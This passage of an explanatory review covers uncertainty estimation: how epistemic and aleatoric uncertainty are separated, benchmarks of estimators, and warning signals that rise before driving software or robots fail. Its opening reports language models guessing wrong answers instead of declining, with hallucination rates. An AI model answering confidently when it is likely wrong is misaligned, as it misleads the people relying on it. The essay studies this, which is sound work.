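Even when a question is clear, a model may guess instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. A model that got 60 out of 100 questions right and had a rate of 50% gave 20 wrong answers and could have declined the other 20.

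| Model and effort setting | Month (2026) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon, high | October | 4% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October | 11% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | October | 50% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | November | 59% |

A model can have a high rate and still know a lot. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answers a larger share of questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2. But a supervisor can draw very different conclusions from a confident answer depending on which model gave it.

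Whether a model should guess depends on the loss, as Bickford Smith and colleagues would expect, so the same probability can justify answering one person but not another. The benchmark's overall score rises by one point for a correct answer and falls by one for a wrong answer, and refusals don't affect it. A model with a chance p of being right gains p − (1 − p) points on average by answering, so it should answer whenever p is above 50%. If wrong answers lost no points, it should always guess. For a clinician who considers a wrong answer nine times as bad as a right one is good, the model should answer only when p is above 90%.

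### The defence of the pair

Kirchhof and colleagues themselves agree that the two terms are worth keeping. The terms convey the rough purpose of an estimate, and the distinction remains useful during training, especially for choosing which examples to learn from. They ask only that researchers define the terms and say what the estimate is for. They also accept that a number is better than a verbal explanation when another program has to act on the estimate, for instance by refusing an answer when the number is above some threshold.

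A result from Bickford Smith and colleagues supports this defence. In their simulations, mutual information was often a poor estimate of how much unlimited data would reduce a model's uncertainty, but choosing training examples by mutual information still produced better predictions than choosing them by total entropy. They suggest that mutual information tracks what the model would learn from the next example more closely than what it would learn in the long run. A crude measure can therefore be good enough for a particular job, although choosing training data is the engineer's job, not the supervisor's.

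The more serious difficulty for the alternative is that it can be hard to know what the loss function should be, as Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge. A missed takeover might scratch a bumper or kill somebody. If taking over has a loss of 20, the driver should do so above a 10% chance of a mistake when the mistake has a loss of 200, and above a 0.2% chance when it has a loss of 10,000. The developer of a general-purpose language model has an even harder problem, because one user might need an answer about a drug dose for a quiz and another might need the same answer for a prescription.

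Entropy also depends on a choice of loss, the log loss, but designers can calculate it without knowing what the user will do. Defenders of the epistemic-aleatoric pair can reasonably call that a first approximation. Alternatively, the system could report the probability of each serious kind of mistake, and the supervisor or her employer could decide how bad each would be. But those probabilities are least reliable when the input is unfamiliar, so she might still need a rough epistemic signal to know when to distrust them.

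## Whether estimators separate the two kinds

A display can show epistemic uncertainty, alone or beside aleatoric uncertainty, only if the software can separate the two. The separation can be imperfect. In the fog example, naming the kind of uncertainty helped the driver as long as the name was wrong less than about 29% of the time. But many widely used estimators produce epistemic and aleatoric values that rise and fall together, and researchers disagree about how much of that is due to the estimators.

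### The main families

Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout estimate both kinds of uncertainty from several predictions for the same input. They usually use the entropy decomposition, which counts disagreement among the predictions as epistemic uncertainty.

An evidential network makes a single prediction and outputs how much evidence supports it. For a yes-or-no question, it might output two imaginary counts, one for yes and one for no. Counts of 7 and 3 mean a 70% probability of yes, give or take about 14 percentage points. Counts of 700 and 300 also mean 70%, but give or take only 1.4 points. The 70% is the prediction, and the margin around it is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. An evidential network takes much less computation than an ensemble.

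Distance-based methods measure how far an input lies from the training data. They usually compare the network's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, because raw pixels are a poor guide to what a picture contains. One such method, the Mahalanobis method, measures the distance to the centre of each class and allows for how widely the class is spread. An inflatable should lie far from every class. This distance doesn't measure noise, so engineers pair it with another estimate, such as the entropy of an ordinary classifier's output.

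These methods fail if the network gives an unfamiliar object almost the same features as a familiar one. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) reduces this problem by limiting how much the network can shrink the differences between inputs. Its last layer then assigns higher uncertainty to features that are farther from those of the training examples.

### What one label per image cannot reveal

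Suppose a car's software outputs a 70% chance of "pedestrian" for each of 1,000 images that it cannot tell apart. If the images are blurred, so that 70% of people would label any one of them "pedestrian", the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the images are clear to people, with 700 showing pedestrians and 300 showing shop dummies, the uncertainty is epistemic, because the software has not learned to tell pedestrians from dummies.

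Training data usually contain one label per image, which gives about 700 "pedestrian" labels either way. The software's 70% is perfectly calibrated in both cases. A second label, from another person who has not seen the first, makes the difference obvious:

| | Blurred images | Clear images |
|---|---|---|
| One label: "pedestrian" | 70% | 70% |
| Two labels: both "pedestrian" | 49% | 70% |
| Two labels: both "not a pedestrian" | 9% | 30% |
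| Two labels that agree | 58% | 100% |

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, consider X-rays for which a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. They point out that the data limit what any training method can establish. If the model cannot distinguish the images in a group and has only one label for each, it cannot learn whether its uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric.

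Ensembles nevertheless produce two estimates from single labels, but only by making assumptions. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) explains that the usual assumption is that similar inputs have similar probabilities, so the labels of neighbouring images can substitute for repeated labels of one image. This assumption fails for the shop dummies. If no member of an ensemble distinguishes dummies from people, the entropy decomposition will count the uncertainty as noise, as it did with the roped inflatable.

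More data of the same kind may not help an estimator separate the two uncertainties. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) gave several methods a large sample from an artificial problem with both slow and rapid variation. An ensemble converged on an answer that missed the rapid variation, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty there was low.

### Learning from pairs of labels

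With two labels per image, engineers can calculate the split from counts. Take the share of pairs in which both labels are "pedestrian" and subtract the square of the share for a single label:

blurred images: 0.49 − 0.70² = 0

clear images: 0.70 − 0.70² = 0.21

The result is the variance of the true probabilities among images that the software treats as alike, so it measures differences the software misses. The total variance of a 70% prediction is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This uncertainty is entirely aleatoric for the blurred images and entirely epistemic for the clear ones.

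Johnson and colleagues turn this into a training method. Their model predicts the first label, then predicts the second after being given the first. With blurred images, the first label doesn't help and the prediction stays at 70%. With clear images, a first label of "pedestrian" should raise the prediction for the second to 100%. The more the first label improves a well-calibrated model's second prediction, the greater the model's epistemic uncertainty. Once trained, the model can generate the first label itself, so nobody has to supply one when the car is on the road.

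If the model is calibrated on pairs, the method also limits how wrong the model's probabilities can be. Suppose the model outputs 70% with an epistemic variance of 0.0005 for many images. For at least 95% of those images, the true probability must be within 10 percentage points of 70%.

Johnson and colleagues tested this on small photographs of animals and vehicles, each of which more than 50 people had labelled. With so many labels they could estimate the true probabilities and check how far each model's predictions were from them. They also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each picture. All the methods trained on pairs of labels, but the older ones treated each pair as two unrelated examples. In the table, "predicted" is the squared error that a method expected in its own probabilities, and "actual" is the error it made:

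| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| SNGP trained to peek | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its epistemic estimate did not change. A supervisor watching that estimate would have had no sign that the system had become much less reliable.

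In another experiment, a simulated agent learned to cross a frozen lake by imitating experts. The experts always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the agent could see the patch only half the time. When it could not, the method detected that the expert's route depended on something the agent did not know, and the agent went round the lake. The agent's uncertainty was aleatoric relative to its own inputs, since more demonstrations would not have shown it the hidden patch, but a supervisor who could see the patch would have resolved the uncertainty at once. Paired labels can therefore reveal some cases, left out by an ordinary epistemic estimate, in which people have information that the model lacks.

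The method needs repeated labels, but many outcomes happen only once. Two people can independently say whether a picture shows a pedestrian, but nobody can replay the crossing to see whether she would step out again. Ahdritz and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a patient's illness takes only one course. Agreement between labelers also doesn't guarantee that the label is right, since both could mistake a shop dummy for a pedestrian.

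Even a perfect split is an average over images that the software treats as alike. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that their aleatoric estimate matches the true average for such a group if the predicted mixture of probabilities matches the real one. Suppose half of the 1,000 images are blurred and half are clear. The labels then agree 79% of the time, and the software correctly reports that half the variance is aleatoric and half epistemic. But no single image has that even split, and the supervisor has to decide about one image at a time.

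### Evidential networks have no reason to report ignorance

Training an evidential network on single labels creates a further problem. Suppose it has to estimate how often a coin lands heads, and its training penalty is the average squared error over the probabilities it considers plausible. For each toss, this comes to

penalty = (average probability − result)² + variance of the plausible probabilities

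where the result is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The variance only ever adds to the penalty, so the network does best by eliminating it. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the lowest penalty goes to a network that is completely certain the probability is 70%. It would be just as certain after 7,000 heads in 10,000. Bengs and colleagues prove that this kind of training gives a network no incentive to represent its ignorance faithfully.

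Engineers can add a second penalty that discourages certainty. Bayesian statistics does something similar with the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data, though the prior matters less as data accumulate. But with such a penalty, the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends partly on what the engineers assumed. Bengs and colleagues note that most methods have settings that directly raise or lower this amount, and that there is no true value to tune them against.

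The second penalty can also cause the opposite failure, in which some uncertainty always remains. This happens if the penalty applies separately to every training example, because its influence then grows as fast as the data's. Shen, Ryu and colleagues report in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) that the epistemic estimates of evidential networks do not vanish even with infinite data. They conclude that these networks are better understood as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs, and that they measure uncertainty badly even when they work well in practice.

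*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extends the criticism to networks that predict quantities and counts. It describes the resulting epistemic measures as relative, not absolute. A higher reading can still mean more ignorance than a lower one, but a reading of 0.3 has no fixed meaning. A carmaker would therefore have to find an alarm threshold by trial rather than from the theory.

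### What mutual information leaves out

Ensembles avoid that problem because they aren't trained to output an epistemic estimate. Engineers calculate it afterwards, usually as the mutual information. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question both this measure and the idea that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty add up to the total uncertainty.

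A high aleatoric estimate limits the epistemic one, because their sum has a ceiling. With two possible outcomes, the total entropy cannot exceed 1 bit. If the average entropy of the ensemble members is already 0.95 bits, the epistemic estimate cannot exceed 0.05 bits, however large the system's actual epistemic uncertainty is. The estimate might therefore barely rise when an unfamiliar object appears in thick fog.

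Mutual information also depends on where on the probability scale the models disagree. If two models output 45% and 55%, it is about 0.007 bits. If they output 0% and 10%, it is about 0.052 bits, roughly seven times as much for the same 10-point gap. Wimmer and colleagues proposed a list of properties that a good epistemic measure should have, and one of them rules out this dependence.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, argue that the dependence can be useful. A measure that ignores it, such as the variance, is always small for rare outcomes, which are often the important ones in safety work. The dependence also suits the driver with a 2% threshold for taking over, who needs to know whether the chance of a mistake is 0% or 10% but not whether it is 45% or 55%.

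### The ImageNet benchmark

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) shaped the current debate with *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented 19 methods, including ensembles, dropout, evidential networks and distance-based methods, and tested them on two sets of photographs. All but one of the methods ran on the larger set, ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

Twelve of the methods allow the entropy decomposition, so the researchers could compare the epistemic and aleatoric estimates for each image. They used the rank correlation, which is 1 if both estimates put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on the smaller collection. Adding more epistemic uncertainty to the data did not lower the correlations much, and a different decomposition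 formula gave similar results.

Some correlation was unavoidable because ImageNet has fewer ambiguous pictures than clear ones, so the models' epistemic uncertainty about the ambiguous ones is also higher. To see how much this could explain, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among people who had labelled the same pictures. The correlations were at most 0.45, well below 0.78, and the researchers attributed the difference to the decomposition formulas.

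One pair of separate methods, the Mahalanobis distance and the entropy of an ordinary classifier, did much better, with a rank correlation of only 0.15. The distance was the best of all the methods at detecting altered pictures, and it was unrelated to human disagreement, as an epistemic estimate should be if the two kinds of uncertainty are themselves unrelated. But the researchers had tuned it on pictures with the same alterations as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared when they made the alterations stronger. It also did not predict which unaltered pictures the classifier would get wrong.

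The aleatoric estimates were mediocre. For nearly all methods, their rank correlation with human disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46. Kirchhof and colleagues add that aleatoric and epistemic estimates have proved about equally good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs and at predicting disagreement among labellers. A supervisor would therefore learn very little from being told which kind an estimate is.

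The methods did better at predicting whether an answer was correct, which is a simpler task. Mucsányi and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer had a higher uncertainty than a right one, where guessing would score 0.5. Most methods scored within 0.014 of an ordinary classifier with no special uncertainty estimate. Evidential networks scored considerably higher, but they made more mistakes, and they lost the advantage when the researchers required similar accuracy. This supports the case for a single estimate, at least on familiar pictures, because an elaborate method adds little to what the classifier already provides.

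ImageNet and the smaller dataset are both used for image classification, but results on one often did not hold on the other. On 9 of 13 tasks, the rankings of methods on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.5 or less.

### How much correlation is legitimate

A high correlation between the two estimates does not by itself prove that an estimator has failed. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024; later version February 2026) argue that if the true quantities are correlated in a dataset, valid estimates of them must be correlated too. If foggy roads are also rare in the training data, for example, the car should report more of both kinds of uncertainty in fog.

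This reply does not refute the ImageNet result, because Mucsányi and colleagues had allowed for unavoidable correlation and still found a large excess. Their allowance is uncertain, however, because they calculated it from a limited number of human labels and the models' own epistemic estimates. Errors in either tend to make a correlation look weaker than it is, so the unavoidable correlation could be above 0.45.

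De Jong and colleagues propose to test separation by changing one kind of uncertainty at a time. They train models on less and less of the data, which should raise only the epistemic estimate. Then they replace more and more of the training labels with random ones, which should raise only the aleatoric estimate. The test must check that the other estimate stays the same each time, because a method that reported total uncertainty under two names would also show the expected increases.

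For an ensemble trained on ImageNet from scratch, with the entropy decomposition, they measured how strongly each estimate moved with the model's error rate:

| Change to the training data | Aleatoric estimate (ideal) | Epistemic estimate (ideal) |
|---|---|---|
| More random labels | 0.999 (1) | 0.015 (0) |
| Fewer images | 0.947 (0) | 0.974 (1) |

The epistemic estimate passed both tests. The aleatoric estimate responded to random labels, as it should, but it responded almost as strongly to the amount of data. On the smaller collection of photographs, it was usually lowest when the models had the least data. A car whose model was trained on too little data might therefore show a reassuringly low aleatoric reading, which supports the earlier warning against displaying that estimate alone.

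De Jong and colleagues also tested Kendall and Gal's approach, in which a network outputs its own noise variance, after adapting it to classification. For every type of model they tried, it separated the two kinds of uncertainty less well on average than the entropy decomposition did, and random labels raised its epistemic estimate as well as its aleatoric one.

Engineers often build a model by taking a network already trained on a large dataset and adjusting it for a new task. Estimators may not separate the two kinds of uncertainty well in such models. De Jong and colleagues made an ensemble from three adjusted copies of the same network. The copies disagreed very little, so the epistemic estimates were tiny, and each estimate responded strongly to the change that should not have affected it, with correlations above 0.9. De Jong and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the earlier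 ImageNet findings, since Mucsányi and colleagues had also started from a trained network.

Toure and Stephens independently found the same weakness. They developed an epistemic measure that shows which classes a model is unsure about. In a network trained as a whole, random labels affected its total less than they affected mutual information. When the researchers adapted an existing network instead, both measures got considerably worse.

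These tests measure averages over a whole dataset. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that an estimator could pass them and still mislabel individual inputs. They advise against trusting separated estimates without testing them thoroughly in the setting where people will use them.

### A comparison with known answers

Nobody knows the true uncertainty of a photograph, so all these studies rely on substitutes such as human disagreement. In August 2026 Wizgall and colleagues published a benchmark in which they could calculate the true uncertainty. They kept the inputs of 13 real data tables, such as chemical measurements of wine, and replaced the outcomes with values from a randomly drawn function plus a known amount of noise. Because they knew how they had drawn the function, they could also work out which other functions were still plausible given a limited sample of data.

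They used three ways of drawing functions, four patterns of noise and two ways of choosing the training sample, which makes 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 tasks. They ran 17 methods on these tasks, ten times each. The average rank correlation with the truth ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic estimates and from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric ones. So the better methods ranked inputs roughly correctly, and the choice of method mattered a lot.

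The two best methods for both kinds of uncertainty were SNGP, in a version that also estimates noise, and another method based on Gaussian processes. The worst were an evidential network and DEUP, Lahlou and colleagues' method, which trains a model to predict its own errors. The ranking changed little between groups of tasks, although methods did somewhat better when the true function was of the kind they assumed.

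A restriction that keeps unlike inputs apart seems to account for much of SNGP's success. SNGP's epistemic estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the truth, compared with 0.38 for a similar method without the restriction. Wizgall and colleagues then added the restriction to eight other neural-network methods. The correlation rose by about 0.1 for the four that rely on one network's features. It did not change for ensembles and dropout, which estimate uncertainty from disagreement between predictions.

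### The deployment gap

Every method's epistemic estimate tracked only part of the true epistemic uncertainty. That uncertainty includes the spread among the functions that are plausible given the data, and also the error that arises when a model uses its data poorly. Wizgall and colleagues call this error the deployment gap.

Suppose the data leave two equally plausible values for a car's average stopping distance on a wet road, 30 and 34 metres. The best prediction is 32 metres, and the variance of the plausible values is 4. But the car's software is too simple to fit the data well, and every member of its ensemble outputs 35 metres. The deployment gap is the squared distance from the best prediction, (35 − 32)² = 9, so

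epistemic uncertainty = 4 + 9 = 13

The ensemble's disagreement is zero, so it measures neither the spread nor the gap. The members do not represent the range of plausible values, and they all make the same mistake.

In the benchmark, all 17 methods tracked the spread better than the whole. A system can therefore be wrong in ways that an epistemic display will tend not to flag. Building a better model from the same data would shrink the deployment gap but not the spread, so engineers may be able to find the gap by comparing models before the system goes into use.

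### Excess entanglement

Entanglement is the tendency of the two estimates to rise and fall together more than the true quantities do. Because Wizgall and colleagues knew the true quantities, they could subtract one correlation from the other. The result depends on whether the true epistemic uncertainty includes the deployment gap:

| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Excess over the truth, spread only | Excess, with deployment gap |
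|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| SNGP | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| NGBoost-NIG, based on decision trees | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

The true spread and the true noise had an average correlation of 0.42, so much of the correlation between the estimates reflected a real one. If epistemic uncertainty means the spread, which most of these methods aim to estimate, the estimates from ensembles, dropout and SNGP were only slightly more correlated than the true values. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that entanglement is less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues had reported.

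The two benchmarks are not directly comparable, though. Wizgall and colleagues tested the methods on small networks that predict quantities from tables, where the variance has no upper limit. Mucsányi and colleagues tested them on large networks that classify photographs. A camera system has more in common with the second benchmark, so the encouraging figures from the first may not apply to it.

Low entanglement also does not guarantee accuracy, since even a random number would be uncorrelated with anything else. The methods with the least excess were not the most accurate. In the table, the ensemble separated the two kinds better than SNGP did, but SNGP estimated both more accurately.

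### Red wine and white wine

Many studies judge an epistemic estimate by whether it can detect out-of-distribution inputs, as the ImageNet benchmark did. Wizgall and colleagues checked whether this is a fair test. They trained the 17 methods on measurements of white wine and used the epistemic estimates to pick out red wines from a mixture of red wines and unseen white ones. The score is the chance that a red wine gets a higher estimate than a white one:

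| Method | All wines | Wines equally far from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Evidential network | 0.482 | 0.569 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

Red wines as a group lie far from white ones, so measuring distance from the training data detected them almost perfectly. The methods ranked much as they had in the main benchmark. The researchers then compared only wines at similar distances from the training data. The trained classifier's score showed that the red wines still had unusual combinations of properties, but most of the methods did little better than guessing, and their ranking no longer matched the main benchmark.

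A car's software may flag an inflatable as unfamiliar because it looks like nothing in the training data, but miss an unfamiliar combination of familiar things, such as a pedestrian walking along a motorway. An epistemic estimate that detects one kind of novelty may not detect another, and it may not measure epistemic uncertainty accurately.

### Medical scans

The evidence from medical images is somewhat more favourable to ensembles. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, trained models to outline lung nodules, throat tumours and parts of the eye. Four or five specialists had outlined each image, so the researchers could compare the models' uncertainty with the specialists' disagreement. They tested 19 combinations of a method for aleatoric uncertainty with a method for epistemic uncertainty.

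If a model separates the two kinds, its epistemic estimate should be better for detecting altered or unfamiliar scans, and its aleatoric estimate better for predicting where specialists disagree. This was true for most combinations and tasks. Ensembles of five models did best overall, and an ensemble of ordinary networks did very well on every task without any special method for aleatoric uncertainty.

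In the other models, the two estimates still affected each other. Success at detecting unfamiliar scans varied with the aleatoric method as well as the epistemic one, though only the epistemic method should have mattered. Some models also had what the researchers call epistemic collapse. Their repeated predictions were nearly identical, so the epistemic estimate almost disappeared and the total nearly equaled the aleatoric estimate. Earlier work had linked this to larger networks. A display that showed only the epistemic estimate from such a system would show almost no uncertainty.

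Christensen and colleagues warn that their measure of entanglement is indirect. An estimate can do badly at a task because the task is hard or the model is weak, rather than because the two kinds of uncertainty are mixed up. The measure is more useful for comparing combinations than for judging any one of them.

### Training each estimate on its own target

Some researchers try to avoid entanglement by training the two estimates separately. When one network learns its predictions and its noise variance together, the learned variance can include error from a poor fit as well as noise. Under Kendall and Gal's penalty, the best noise variance for a group of similar inputs is the average squared error of the predictions for that group. If the real noise has a variance of 1 and the predictions are all 2 units too high, the network will learn a variance of 1 + 2² = 5. The larger variance then weakens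 the training signal that would correct the predictions.

*HybridFlow* (Van Katwyk and Bergen, 2025) addresses this by first training a separate network to learn the full range of outcomes for each input. The variance of outcomes drawn from this network is the aleatoric estimate. A second model, which can be an ensemble or use dropout, then makes the prediction and supplies the epistemic estimate. In tests that included estimating distances in photographs and simulating ice sheets, its uncertainty estimates matched the model's errors better than those of existing methods. But in most data, the first network still has only one outcome per input to learn from, and if it fits the data badly, its errors can again look like noise.

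In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) give each estimate its own part of the network and its own training target. The aleatoric part learns to predict how much human labellers disagree. If three out of five people call a comment about "interesting food" positive and two are unsure, the target is the entropy of a 60–40 split, 0.97 bits. The epistemic part learns to predict the size of the model's error. Neither part affects the other during training. The correlation between the two estimates stayed above 0.7 in the older methods the researchers compared, and fell to about zero in theirs.

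This design learns from extra information, so it is not subject to the proof by Tomov and colleagues that answer probabilities alone cannot separate the two kinds. Learning this way requires several labels for each training example, which are expensive in medicine and impossible to get for events that happen once. Mukherjee and colleagues also stress that separate training does not guarantee that the estimates measure what their names suggest, so researchers have to test this. In their own tests, the aleatoric estimate followed the labellers' disagreement, and the epistemic estimate was more sensitive to errors and to the amount of data.

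Two doubts remain about the design. A correlation of zero between the two estimates is correct only if the true quantities are unrelated, and Wizgall and colleagues found that they often are not. The training target for the epistemic part also includes noise. If 60% of labellers consider a comment positive, the best possible prediction is 60%, which is still 40 points away from the label "positive". The epistemic part is trained to count that gap as epistemic uncertainty, although it comes entirely from disagreement among the labellers.

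## Which estimates rise before an automated system fails

An estimate that reliably rises a few seconds before a car leaves the road helps the driver, even if it is mislabelled and mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Researchers have therefore compared estimates directly with failures. Their conclusions depend on what they want an estimate to predict, and they have used three easily confused targets.

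### Wrong outputs, unfamiliar inputs and avoidable losses

Engineers may want a warning when the system's next output is wrong, when its input is unfamiliar, or when a better-informed predictor would do better. These do not always coincide:

| Situation | Output often wrong | Input unfamiliar | Better-informed predictor would do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at the kerb looking at a phone | Yes | No | No |
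| Straight, empty road after the first snowfall | No | Yes | No |
| Shop dummies that the car takes for pedestrians | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inflatable on a rope | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the snowy road, the white verges look unlike anything in the training data, but the car only has to steer straight ahead, and it does so correctly.

A warning of wrong outputs should be based on total uncertainty, because an output can be wrong through noise or through ignorance. A warning that a better-informed predictor would do better should be based on regret, which is epistemic. Unfamiliarity is different from both total uncertainty and regret. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* explains that the ideal detector of unfamiliar inputs compares how common an input is in the new setting with how common it was in training. If a certain kind of image makes up 1 in 100 photographs from a new town and 1 in 10,000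 training photographs, the ratio is 100. No other score catches more of the new images than this ratio does at the same rate of false alarms. The ratio does not depend on the model's prediction for the image or on its accuracy.

In a 2025 position paper, Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued that classifiers are not trained to detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier's total uncertainty partly reflects noise in the labels, and its epistemic uncertainty disappears as the training data grow, even for images unlike any in those data. For example, a classifier trained on millions of images of cats and dogs may assign high confidence to the label "dog" for a fox, because it was trained only to choose between the two.

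*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* shows how far the targets can diverge in a small artificial problem where the true curve is known. A model learns the curve from 50 points. The curve changes rapidly with little noise at one end and slowly with a lot of noise at the other, and a stretch in between has hardly any training data. For each target, the paper identifies the fifth of the inputs that an ideal signal would flag. The signal for large expected errors flags the noisy end, the signal for regret flags places where the model missed the true curve, and the signal for unfamiliarity flags the stretch with little data. Of the inputs flagged for expected error or regret, only 26% are flagged for both. For expected error and unfamiliarity, the overlap is at most 1%.

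### Simulated cars that leave the road

SelfOracle, an early warning system for driving software, measures only how unfamiliar a camera image is. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues presented it in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then redraws it. They trained the autoencoder on sunny roads, so it redraws sunny roads well and snowy ones badly. The warning signal is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the redrawn ones. They fitted a probability curve to this signal during normal driving and set the alarm at a level that normal driving should rarely exceed. SelfOracle computes the signal from the camera image alone, without using anything from the network that steers the car.

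SelfOracle was tested in Udacity's driving simulator. Three steering networks each drove on three tracks in eight conditions, including sun, rain, snow, fog and changing daylight. An alarm counted as a success only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. SelfOracle predicted 77% of these failures, up to six seconds ahead, and raised false alarms in 1% of the time windows in normal conditions.

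The results for one steering network, NVIDIA's DAVE-2, show the trade-off between missed failures and false alarms:

| Intended rate of false alarms | Failures predicted | False alarms in sun | False alarms in unusual conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76% | 4.2% | 13.4% |
| 1% | 55% | 0.3% | 5.8% |

False alarms were more common in unusual conditions, where an image can look strange even though the car is driving correctly. At the 5% setting, SelfOracle raised 149 correct alarms and 304 false ones in those conditions. Each window lasted about three seconds, so even a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 12 false alarms per hour, which would be tiring for a driver.

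Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether steering networks themselves could supply a better signal. They trained ensembles of DAVE-2 networks on sunny roads and used the variance of the members' steering angles as the uncertainty estimate. They also tried Monte Carlo dropout. The test used 265 failures at 30 mph in the same simulator. Some happened in extreme weather or darkness, some in milder rain, fog or snow, and others in sunshine because the researchers had put a deliberately faulty network in control.

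The table gives the results three seconds before the failure. The first figure is the share of failures predicted, and the second is the share of alarms that were correct:

| Cause of failure | SelfOracle | Dropout, 32 runs | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme conditions | 89%, 70% | 96%, 23% | 100%, 43% | 100%, 100% |
| Milder weather | 62%, 33% | 63%, 21% | 70%, 72% | 70%, 72% |
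| Faulty network in sunshine | 41%, 56% | 88%, 60% | 81%, 100% | 81%, 94% |

The failures in sunshine are the most informative because the output was bad even though the road looked much as it had in training. SelfOracle therefore missed 59% of these failures, while the ensemble of five missed 19%. However, Grewal and colleagues calculated the ensemble's variance from recordings of earlier simulations, using fault-free networks that were not steering at the time, so the result does not show that a faulty network would detect its own faults. The variance may have risen because the car was already drifting towards the edge of the road, a view that was rare in the networks' training data.

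In extreme conditions, the ensemble of 50 detected most failures without any false alarms, but more than half of the smaller ensemble's alarms were false. The paper's summary attributes the first result to ensembles in general. The share of correct alarms also depends on how often the car fails during the test. Real cars seldom leave the road, so a much larger share of the same detector's alarms would be false in everyday use.

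The warnings may also come too late for a person. The ensemble of five predicted every failure of all three types one second ahead, but only 84% on average three seconds ahead. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in the simulator that found three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at that speed, but the drivers in the heartbeat study had seven seconds to take over. A three-second warning is more useful to software that can brake or stop by itself than to a driver who is looking at a tablet.

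The ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image on a desktop processor, and the ensemble of 50 took 17.7. Real-time epistemic estimates, which Kendall and Gal had left to future research, are now practical for small steering networks like these.

Neither of these studies calculated an aleatoric estimate. In 2018, Rhiannon Michelmore, Marta Kwiatkowska and Yarin Gal had used uncertainty estimates to predict crashes up to five seconds ahead and found mutual information a promising indicator. These results are good evidence that disagreement among networks rises before many failures. They do not show whether an aleatoric estimate would have risen as early, so they cannot establish which kind a driver should see.

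### Robot arms

FAIL-Detect, a failure detector for robots that Chen Xu and colleagues published in 2025, treats unfamiliarity as a sign of failure. It learns only from successful attempts at a task and combines the robot's observations and planned actions into a single score, which its designers intend to capture epistemic uncertainty. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds the normal range for successful attempts. Diff-DAgger similarly has a robot call for help when a planned action looks unlike the training data.

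SAFE, published by Qiao Gu and colleagues in the same year, predicts failure directly. It works with robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A small network reads the model's internal signals and outputs the likelihood that the task will fail. Gu and colleagues trained it on successful and failed attempts and tested it on tasks that were not in its training data. SAFE doesn't distinguish failures caused by noise from those caused by ignorance, but training it requires letting robots fail often enough to provide examples. Such failures are tolerable when a robot arm drops a cup but unacceptable when a car hits a pedestrian, which is one reason to want a signal that needs no examples of failure.

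### Fifteen methods and the true regret

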